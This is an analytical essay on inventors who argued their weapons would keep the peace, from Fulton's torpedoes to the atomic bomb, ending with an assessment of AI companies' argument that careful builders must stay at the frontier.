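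India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied it. India fired missiles into Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery for four days. Indian missiles hit air bases deep inside Pakistan before a ceasefire on 10 May. India had not struck back after the 2008 attack on Mumbai, but it sent soldiers across the Line of Control in Kashmir in 2016 and aircraft into undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* finds that deterrence "undoubtedly" helped prevent full-scale war between the two after 1998, but that India raised the intensity in the three crises from 2016 to 2025. If each side learns from one crisis that it can safely go a little further in the next, they will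 keep escalating until they go too far.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that nuclear weapons can protect an attacker. Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in 1994 in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so Ukraine may never have been able to use the warheads. When the invasion began, President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences worse than any in their history. NATO countries sent weapons but not armies. A government that expects to gain from fighting its neighbour alone, but to lose if other countries join in, will attack only if it can keep them out, and a nuclear arsenal is a good way to do that.

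The same fear held Russia back. It did not attack the bases in Poland through which the weapons passed. It also did not respond with a nuclear attack when Ukraine advanced into Kursk, or when Ukrainian drones struck long-range bombers at bases as far away as Siberia in June 2025.

### Cuba in 1962 and the false alarm of 1983

The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that nuclear deterrence works on leaders. In October 1962 the United States had seven or eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he chose a blockade. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. Both men recoiled from war, much as Nobel had hoped civilised nations would.

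During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev nearly lost control of the decision to go to war. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. Another American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine *B-59* to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to an officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing it, because the story depends mostly on one man's memory.

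On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real attack would not begin with so few missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert. A 1990 American intelligence review concluded that Soviet leaders may have feared an attack. Some historians who have since studied Soviet records think the danger was much smaller.

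The attack rule doesn't apply to the false alarm Petrov faced, since neither government wanted to attack. A threat of 10,000 in damage can't prevent a satellite error. It can make a false alarm more dangerous, because a government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them on a warning.

Conventional wars create more chances for such mistakes. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a conventional war that can turn nuclear by accident. In the model, a state's conventional forces affect both who wins and how long the fighting lasts, and a longer war leaves more time for an accident.

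### One per cent a year

A small annual risk of nuclear war adds up over decades. If the risk were 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent. The chance of at least one would therefore be about 55 per cent.

| Yearly risk | Chance of at least one nuclear war in 80 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 8 per cent |
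| 0.5 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 96 per cent |

Nobody knows the yearly risk of war. It was surely higher in 1962 than in 1995. The peace so far is strong evidence against an average of 4 per cent, but it would be unsurprising at either 1 or 0.1 per cent. Participants in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely about the danger. Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later thought the risk of nuclear war might have been as low as one in a hundred.

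The uncertainty matters because the bomb may have saved millions of lives and still have been a bad bet. Clauset estimates that a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War should occur once every 161 years on average. That war killed about 65 million people, including civilians, which averages 400,000 a year over 161 years. Suppose that nuclear weapons prevent all such wars, but that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. The bomb then saves as many lives as it takes if a nuclear war occurs once every 2,500 years on average, a yearly risk of 0.04 per cent. If world wars would otherwise have occurred every 40 years, the break-even risk is about 0.16 per cent. Anyone who thinks the true risk is near 1 per cent should conclude that the bomb takes more lives on average than it saves, even though it has not yet caused a nuclear war.

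### Arms control in 2026

Treaties were one way to lower that risk. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their missile defences, which left each vulnerable to the other. Tesla, by contrast, had wanted every country to have a defensive wall. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and in 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield for the whole country, the Golden Dome.

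New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia stopped taking part in its inspections and data exchanges in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, nearly nine-tenths of them American or Russian. China has about 600, but its arsenal is growing faster than theirs, and Trump has said he wants it to join any new agreement. Including China makes the bargaining harder. Two rivals can settle on equal numbers, but if each of three wants as many warheads as the other two combined, no set of numbers will satisfy them all.

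## What inventors could control once the weapon existed

Before nuclear weapons, most inventors had to find a buyer for their weapon, and their arguments for peace depended on which countries had it. Fulton wanted torpedoes for countries with weak navies, and Tesla wanted every country to have his defensive wall. An inventor could usually choose his first customer, but he had much less say about the second and almost none about how either used the weapon.

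### Fulton's three governments

Fulton went to France first, while it was at war with Britain. The Illinois State Museum's *Second attempt to introduce the submarine* gives the terms he proposed in October 1798. France would pay him 500,000 francs once his submarine had taken or destroyed one English warship, plus 100 francs for each pound of calibre of the guns on every ship he put out of action. By my reckoning, the second payment would have come to about 156,000 francs for a typical British 74-gun ship, whose guns had a combined calibre of about 1,560 pounds.

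Nine days later he wrote about peace to Paul Barras, one of the five Directors who then governed France. He argued that the loss of a few ships would terrify English sailors and that English republicans would rise. Free seas, he said, would then guarantee "perpetual peace to all maritime nations". France later let him build a submarine, but a hostile navy minister made him put the project aside in 1801.

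The British government sent an agent to Paris in 1803 to fetch Fulton. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Fulton thought there must be some mistake, since Britain had no interest in using submarines. The agent said that ministers would rather have him working for England than against it. Under the contract he signed on 20 July 1804, Fulton would get £40,000 for torpedoing a French warship. He would get the same amount if a commission decided that the invention worked but that using it would be unwise.

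This made sense for Britain, since a successful torpedo would deprive it of command of the sea, as Lord St Vincent told Fulton. Sir Evan Nepean, a former Secretary to the Admiralty, had reached a similar view after the first big torpedo raid on Boulogne in 1804, expecting the French to use torpedoes in return.

By the end of 1805 Nelson had won at Trafalgar, Napoleon's army had left the Channel coast, and Britain had less need of Fulton. He asked for £60,000 and £2,400 a year for life to let the invention "lie dormant". In January 1806 he told Pitt that he had come to England mainly to show that he could do the country "an infinite injury", which ministers could prevent by making an arrangement with him. Pitt died that month. The arbitrators who heard Fulton's claim thought storms would wash his mines ashore, and that keeping them from France was not worth £40,000. He received £15,000 in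 fees and salary.

Back in the United States, Fulton found a sympathetic reader in Thomas Jefferson. In letters that Monticello has published, Jefferson told him in 1807 that torpedoes would be valuable for defending harbours, but that no government could justify "trusting solely to an engine not yet sufficiently tried". Later he wrote that torpedoes would do for cities what vaccination had done for mankind. Yet he expected that there would still be navies "for the plunder of commerce on the high seas", a gap in Fulton's argument that the U-boats exposed a century later.

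### Nobel's powder and the charge of treason

Alfred Nobel lived in Paris and tried to sell ballistite, his smokeless powder, to France. The French army already had a smokeless powder, which the chemist Paul Vieille had developed in 1884. Bergman (2013), in *Alfred Nobel's 1889 ballistite tests in France*, describes letters showing that the army nevertheless tested Nobel's samples. The war minister, Charles de Freycinet, suggested better sizes for the flakes. But officials reminded Nobel that they didn't have to buy his powder even if it proved better.

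Nobel signed his first contract that same year with Italy, which was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary against France. Lemmel recounts in *Alfred Nobel's house in Paris* that the French accused him of "high treason against France" and that he had to close his laboratory at Sevran, outside the city. Forced out of France, he moved to San Remo in 1891, when Italy already had his powder.

Within a few years, Italy, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Sweden and Norway were using Nobel's powder, according to the blog Firearms History. Project Runeberg's *Sweden. Its People and its Industry* says Sweden used it only for cannon and torpedoes, and loaded its rifles with a powder of German origin. If the blog's list is right, Italy and Austria-Hungary both had Nobel's powder when they went to war with each other in 1915.

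Britain benefited from Nobel's ballistite without paying him. In 1889 Sir Frederick Abel, a War Office chemist, and James Dewar, a Cambridge professor, tested ballistite and rejected it because of a serious flaw. Bergman (2022) explains in *The Technological Need* that they then improved on it to make cordite. Nobel claimed that his patent covered cordite. Grace's Guide reports that the courts decided against him after lawsuits in 1894 and 1895, based on how heavily the makers had nitrated the guncotton.

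Nobel had only partial control even at Bofors, the gun factory he bought in 1894. He had already promised a Stockholm company the Swedish rights to all his military powders, and he was content to use Bofors for experiments. In *Nobel's long-distance correspondence led to gunpowder startup in Karlskoga*, Beckmann shows from Nobel's letters with Ragnar Sohlman, his young assistant there, that Sohlman wanted to manufacture gunpowder. Nobel died in December 1896, and Bofors started making gunpowder in 1898.

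### One gun, several armies

Hiram Maxim was a good showman, but Basil Zaharoff, who sold the rival Nordenfeldt gun, outmaneuvered him. Invention & Technology describes the Austrian trials of 1887, where Maxim shot the emperor's initials into a target with 330 bullets in thirty seconds, but Zaharoff got the order. Before a trial in Italy, Zaharoff got Maxim's gunner too drunk to perform. At other trials, he sabotaged the gun or swapped the ammunition for bad cartridges.

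Zaharoff sold one Nordenfeldt submarine to Greece, then two to Turkey to counter the Greek one, and then, by one account, two more to Greece. In other accounts, the last buyer was Russia. Each sale gave the next government a reason to buy. Maxim merged his company with Nordenfeldt's in 1888, and when Vickers, the British arms firm, bought the business in the 1890s, it also took on Zaharoff.

Maxim's company had also licensed a Berlin manufacturer to make the gun, which led to the MG 08, the German army's standard machine gun in 1914. Russia built Maxims at its state arsenal in Tula, and Britain used a lighter version made by Vickers. So when the Germans and Russians fought in East Prussia that August, both sides fired variants of the same gun. Invention & Technology says Germany had 12,500 machine guns at the outbreak of war, though by other counts the field army had fewer than 5,000. It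 also says that British troops landing at Gallipoli in 1915 came under fire from guns that Zaharoff had sold to the Turks. Historians still disagree about how many machine guns the Turks had at the landings.

John Holland's submarines were sold to customers he probably didn't want. He had first worked with Irish revolutionaries who hoped to sink the Royal Navy, but the Royal Navy's own first submarines were Hollands, which Vickers built under licence from 1901. In 1904, while Russia and Japan were at war, the company that owned his patents sold the *Fulton* to Russia and other submarines to Japan. The Japanese boats arrived too late to fight. By then Holland had lost control of the company to its financiers, and he resigned that year.

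### Tesla and the Soviet Union

Tesla offered his particle beam to many potential funders. PBS's *A Weapon to End War* reports that he asked the banker J. P. Morgan Jr for money, tried to interest the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain, and in 1937 sent a technical paper to governments including those of the United States, Canada, France and Yugoslavia. The Soviet government is the only one known to have paid him.

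The Soviet side of the deal survives in documents that Tank Archives' *Tesla's Death Ray* (2013) translates. In July 1934 Tesla contacted the Soviet mission in New York and offered his invention to the one government that, he said, was fighting for peace. Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, told Stalin that the claim was close to science fiction but that Tesla's name gave it some credibility. He thought 25,000 dollars a small risk, and the Politburo approved it in December. (Within five years the government Tesla had praised for fighting for peace had invaded Poland and Finland.)

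After Tesla died in January 1943, American officials asked John G. Trump, an MIT engineer, to go through his papers. Trump (1943), in *Nikola Tesla FBI Files*, found an agreement with Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. It was dated 20 April 1935 and acknowledged receipt of payment. PBS and Distillations' *The Undying Appeal of Nikola Tesla's "Death Ray"* date the payment to 1939, but the agreement and a Soviet official's report of July 1935 contradict them.

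Tesla's promises shrank as the contract approached. The engineers who first met him reported that his particles would fly thousands of miles at close to the speed of light. The agreement specified a range of at least a hundred miles and a top speed of at least 350 miles a second, about a fifth of one per cent of the speed of light. He had also said that he had tested the system in his laboratory, but once he had the money, he told the Soviet official that he couldn't test it without a subsidy. According to a summary on Tesla Universe's *Nikola Tesla FBI Files*, he was answering technical questions from Soviet engineers by November 1935. Trump concluded that the method was unworkable.

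Meanwhile, the Soviet government had its own scientists looking for death rays. Borisov (2013), in *Echoes of Nikola Tesla's invention of 'death rays' in the USSR*, reports that a Leningrad institute built powerful radio generators and found that they could disrupt engines only in old wooden aeroplanes. In 1937 the police arrested the institute's director and ten engineers, who spent two years in prison. Their generators later proved useful for radar, and in 1938 the institute helped to build a station that could detect aircraft 100 kilometres away. British radar also grew out of interest in death rays. Early in 1935 the Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt about a radio death ray, and he replied that it was hopeless but that radio might detect aircraft.

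### Building the bomb before Germany

The scientists who began the American and British atomic bomb programmes thought that Nazi Germany was about to have the weapon and that somebody better had to build it first. This is the clearest early case of the responsible-builder argument.

Physicists had good reason to fear a German bomb. Two German chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Leo Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, gave the British government a rough design. They wrote that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, so the best answer to a German one was to threaten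 to use a similar bomb in return. They argued that Britain should therefore start work even if it never meant to attack with the bomb.

The argument for racing Germany to the bomb depends on the chance of a German monopoly, which can change. Suppose that a German monopoly would do 1,000 units of harm, and that an Allied bomb would do 100, whether through its use or by teaching other countries how to make one. If racing cuts the chance of a German monopoly from 0.3 to 0.1, it avoids 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 units of harm and causes 100, so racing is right. But if the chance is only 0.02 without racing, racing avoids at most 20 units and still causes 100. Anyone who builds for this reason therefore has to keep checking on the rival and be ready to stop.

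Germany kept its programme small after 1942, when its army decided that a bomb would come too late for the war. The Allies had strong evidence of this by the end of November 1944, when an American intelligence team read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in newly captured Strasbourg, but work on the Allied bomb continued. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the first test came ten weeks later. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that he didn't think the laboratory had ever worked harder than in the months after the German surrender. By then the aim was to use the bomb against Japan, which nobody seriously expected to have one.

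Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, quit before the bomb was finished, but his departure didn't delay it. He had accepted the work only as a way to deter Hitler. Rotblat later wrote that in March 1944 he had heard General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he left at Christmas. He seems to have been the only scientist to leave for this reason. Others, he recalled, were curious to see whether the theory worked, or thought the time to object was after the test, and some worried about their careers. He agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, and security officers suspected him of spying.

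Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In the Franck Report of June 1945, a committee under James Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel prize in physics, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed showing the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. Franck had joined the project on the understanding that he could put his views to senior officials. He did so, but a panel that included Oppenheimer advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Groves held up Szilard's petition, which Truman probably never saw.

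### A monopoly of four years

From August 1945 the United States was the only country with the bomb, which was the position that proponents of the responsible-builder argument had wanted. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the authority was running, the United States would stop making bombs and get rid of those it had.

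The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy its bombs first and discuss inspection afterwards. Each side's proposal put the first risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed with no way of knowing what was happening in Soviet laboratories. In July 1946, during the talks, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

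The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less than it had hoped. The country did not attack the Soviet Union, though some prominent people urged it to threaten war, and this supports the argument. But the bomb didn't get Soviet troops out of eastern Europe or stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. In 1946 Congress also ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, so Britain made its own and tested it in 1952.

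On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Groves had expected the American monopoly to last perhaps twenty years, and as late as July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Franck Report was nearly right in estimating that others could overcome the American head start in three or four years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the design to Moscow, and the historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The Soviet programme had been small before Hiroshima, but Stalin made it a state priority within two weeks of the bombing. The American project, begun out of fear of a German bomb, had therefore sped up the Soviet one.

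### Would somebody else have built it?

People who build dangerous things often say that somebody else would have done it anyway. The dates give this some support.

| Weapon | First maker | Next maker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-cranked machine gun | Gatling, 1862 | French *mitrailleuse*, 1867 | 5 years |
| Fully automatic machine gun | Maxim, 1884 | John Browning, about 1890 | 6 years |
| Smokeless military powder | Vieille, 1884 | Nobel, 1887 | 3 years |
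| American petrol-engined submarine | Holland, 1897 | Lake, 1897 | Months |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |

The Gardner gun followed in 1874 and the Nordenfeldt in 1877. By March 1881 the British could test a Gatling, a Nordenfeldt and two competing versions of the Gardner side by side, according to the American Society of Arms Collectors. Without Gatling's gun, the army would have had the others to choose from.

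William Gardner was replaceable even in his own factory. The Gardner Gun Company in London had an order from the Royal Navy worth £105,000, and its manager, John Norton, complained that he had never seen a man as slow as Gardner. In July 1882 Norton wrote home that the shop ran "much better when Gardner is away". The directors removed him that September and kept making his guns. Meanwhile, Pratt & Whitney, which had bought the American rights, was selling a modified version, and in 1883 the two companies competed for the same Italian order.

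But we can't tell from the gaps between these dates how long the world would have waited if the first inventor had refused, because the second maker had usually heard about the first. Abel and Dewar had Nobel's powder to work from. The Soviet physicists had stolen plans for the bomb and knew that it worked, which was just as valuable.

The bomb also needed far more than an inventor. The Manhattan Project cost about two billion dollars and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. In 1945 no other country was close. Germany had decided against building a bomb, Japan's efforts were tiny, and Britain had concluded that it couldn't build the plants alone in wartime. So no one else would have built the bomb by 1945, though someone very probably would have in the 1950s. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without its spies, but his estimate still assumes that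 an American bomb prompted the effort. A delay of even five or ten years would have meant no atomic bombing of Japan, and the first nuclear crisis might have come in a calmer decade or a worse one.

### Inventors who kept quiet

Leonardo da Vinci wrote in a notebook of about 1508 that he knew a way to stay under water for as long as he could go without food. He said he would not publish it because men were evil and would use it to break open ships from below and drown the crews. The note is admirable but hard to learn from, because nobody knows whether his method would have worked, and he had earlier offered the Duke of Milan many other weapons.

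Ascanio Sobrero kept his discovery of nitroglycerin secret for over a year. But, as Sachs recounts, chemists everywhere were excited about guncotton, a similar explosive that Christian Schönbein had announced in 1846, and Sobrero decided he couldn't hide his own for ever. He published in 1847.

Szilard made the most serious attempt at control. He patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Early in 1939 he asked other physicists to hold back their results on uranium. Most American physicists were willing, but the plan failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris wouldn't join. In April the group published its finding that a splitting uranium atom releases several neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Within days German scientists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

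Szilard's second attempt at secrecy may have mattered a great deal. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish their measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a discouraging result from impure graphite, and the German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Some historians think the Germans knew about the impurities but judged pure graphite too expensive. If secrecy did hold the Germans back, it worked because only a few laboratories could have made the measurement and Szilard needed to persuade just one of them.

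Stopping publication can also reveal a secret. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one.

John Trump refused to work on weapons. An MIT colleague quoted in Distillations recalled that people came to Trump for three decades because he could make powerful beams of particles, and that he used them to treat cancer and sterilise sewage sludge but "didn't touch the weapons stuff". Both superpowers worked on beam weapons without him.

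### Sincerity and sales

A promise of peace helped inventors sell horrible weapons by giving ministers something respectable to say about buying them. Fulton put one in his letter to Barras after his terms alone had failed. But a weapon could sell without such a promise. Maxim sold his gun around the world while hardly mentioning peace, and the closest he comes to it in Invention & Technology is the remark that "only a barbarian" would send men to certain death in front of the gun.

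A claim that helps a sale tells us little about what the seller believed, so what he told people who weren't buying is better evidence. Evidence of this kind for Fulton's sincerity is fairly good. In November 1798 he wrote to a friend, Joshua Gilpin, that he would help no party unless he clearly saw that it would remove an obstacle to "a Lasting Peace". The evidence for Nobel is stronger. He argued for years with Bertha von Suttner, who bought nothing from him and thought he was wrong. His biographer Ingrid Carlberg, as reported by Seed Daily, finds that he saw no contradiction between pacifism and the arms business. Yet when he wrote to Sohlman in 1895 about a shell designed to explode inside an armoured ship, he sounded like any other arms maker, looking forward to "high spirits at Bofors" when it worked.

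An inventor who talked of peace before he had anything to sell is more likely to have meant it. By this test, Nobel, who wished for a war-ending weapon eleven years before ballistite, seems more sincere than Gatling or Orville Wright, who made their claims after years of selling.

An inventor's choice of customers can also be evidence of his sincerity, depending on his argument. Someone who believed in mutual terror would want every army to have the weapon, so Nobel's sales to rival powers are consistent with both sincerity and greed. Tesla's offers to half a dozen governments are equally uninformative. But Fulton's theory was that torpedoes would free weak countries from strong navies, and he took them to the strongest navy in the world. Worse, he offered to keep them secret in return for a pension. If he really thought they would bring perpetual peace, he was offering to give up that peace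 for money. In his defence, he published the whole system in 1810, in a book any weak country could buy. He probably believed in his theory and also wanted to be rich.

Tesla is the hardest to judge. He misled the Soviet engineers about his tests. He also left a box in a hotel vault with a note saying it held a prototype worth 10,000 dollars, but Trump opened it and found an ordinary instrument for measuring electrical resistance. Distillations suggests the box was bogus security for an unpaid bill. Yet according to a file on Tesla Universe, Tesla was still announcing the beam on his 84th birthday, in July 1940, when he said he was ready to give the secret to the United States government. He may have been a swindler seeking publicity or an old man who had convinced himself that the beam would work.

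The most telling evidence would be an inventor turning down a sale or giving up work because the weapon no longer served the purpose he had claimed for it. The weapon inventors left very little such evidence. Rotblat stopped working on the bomb and went home in 1944, when he lost his reason for building it.

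## The argument that careful companies should build dangerous AI first

Several companies that build the most capable AI models defend their work with the responsible-builder argument, much as Joseph Rotblat at first defended his work on the atomic bomb. In their version, careful builders must at least keep up with the leader, even if they are not always first.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on why they exist

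On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and in that case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email came out in a lawsuit between the two men, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints it. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes the next lines, in which Altman suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit and whose staff would earn something like start-up pay. The two men and several others founded OpenAI that December.

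In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. It also promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The company defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise follows from the argument, since a company that only wants a careful builder to win should be content if another careful builder wins.

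Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Claude's Constitution*, a document the company uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that it is peculiar to develop a technology they think may be among the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they would rather have safety-focused companies at the frontier than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

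Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety researchers need the largest models. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how problems and methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who have them can prove it. Anthropic also admitted that safety research could hasten the release of dangerous systems, and called the choice a balancing act.

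So Anthropic only needs to keep up, but its chief executive wants democracies to lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei saw "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace", so he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and a share in AI's benefits as the carrot. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. When governments met in Paris in February 2025 to discuss AI, Anthropic complained that they had paid too little attention to "the need for democracies to keep the lead".

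In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explained why he thinks nobody can stop AI development: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He added that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped.

Altman's argument has changed more. In 2015 he wanted the right people to get AGI first. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and that OpenAI wants to put AGI in as many hands as possible. He expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious safety problems together before going further. Euronews (2026) notes that the promise to step aside for a safer project is gone. It also quotes a blog post in which Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" and says the only solution is for "no one to have the ring".

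Amodei worries about concentrated power too, but he also fears that giving everyone a genius-level AI would help a disturbed loner make a plague. Sharing AI as widely as possible would increase that danger unless the safeguards held.

### The five premises

The argument for building rests on five claims:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it.
2. A company can be careful and still stay near the front.
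3. Having a careful company there makes AI less dangerous.
4. That company will hold back when its own models become too dangerous.
5. That company, and not somebody else, will control what it builds.

### Who else is building it

Many other developers are building AI models. Between October and early December 2026, Meta, Amazon, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba, and the French company Mistral all released new ones. Moonshot also published the weights (the numbers that make up the model) of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with enough hardware can run it or remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) reports that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

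If Anthropic or OpenAI closed tomorrow, somebody else would very probably build an equally capable model before long. That supports Amodei's claim about a single company much more than his larger claim that it is "fundamentally untenable" for everybody to stop together.

Having many rivals does make an agreement harder, but nearly all of them depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips. Amodei himself calls denying chips to China simple and extremely effective, and he estimates that China is several years behind the United States in making them in quantity. Governments that can track chips well enough to withhold them could probably also learn a good deal about who is training large models, which they would need to know to enforce a joint halt. Amodei argues that no "meaningful enforcement mechanism" exists and that the prize is too valuable for an autocracy to give up. He may be right, but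 this is a political forecast that no government has yet seriously tested.

He does see room for a slight slowdown. If chip controls hold the autocracies back for a few years, he suggests, democracies can use that buffer to build more carefully. With a three-year lead, for example, they could use two years for testing and still be a year ahead. But the best downloadable Chinese models are only months behind, so democracies have little time to use this way at the moment.

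### Staying near the front

Companies that describe themselves as careful are at the front. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On the same index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. But leads don't last long. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place only three weeks earlier.

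Anthropic's own history suggests that a company can wait and survive. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became widely known. Anthropic began releasing Claude once the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public already had, and the company still caught up. This is only one case, though, and a delay now would cost far more in sales.

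Staying near the front of AI development takes enormous sums of money. Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as "central to our mission", because it pays for research on the largest models and gives Anthropic a say in industry norms and policy. In November 2026 the company raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public (Associated Press, November 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is supposed to hold the company to its mission. Nobody will know whether it can do so against shareholders who want growth until the two badly disagree.

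OpenAI has moved further from its non-profit beginnings. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the word "safely" disappeared from the statement when the company restructured as a for-profit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter didn't contain the word either. The missing promise to assist a safer rival matters more, because keeping it would have required the company to give something up.

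Rankings also can't show which companies are careful. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33. So a Chinese company gave up some ability for safety, which people who make this argument would not expect of a competitor. Moonshot then published the model's weights, a risk that Anthropic would not take with its best models.

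### What a careful company changes

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 10 per cent if a careful company stays out of the race, and that the disaster would come from whichever company is leading at the critical moment. If the careful company joins, it has a one-in-four chance of being that leader, and its own model would carry a risk of only 4 per cent. Joining therefore lowers the total risk to 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.5 per cent.

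But joining also affects the other companies. If they hurry because they have one more competitor, and their risk rises to 12 per cent, the total is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 12 = 10 per cent, and the careful company has not reduced the risk. If they copy its safety methods instead, and their risk falls to 8 per cent, the total is 7 per cent.

The result is worse if any company, not just the leader, can cause the disaster. Four companies that each carry an independent risk of 3 per cent have a combined risk of about 11.5 per cent. Adding a fifth company with a risk of only 1 per cent raises the total to about 12.4 per cent. Amodei accepts that the worst companies "can still be a danger to everyone" however good the best ones are. On this view, a careful company adds to the danger unless it makes the others safer.

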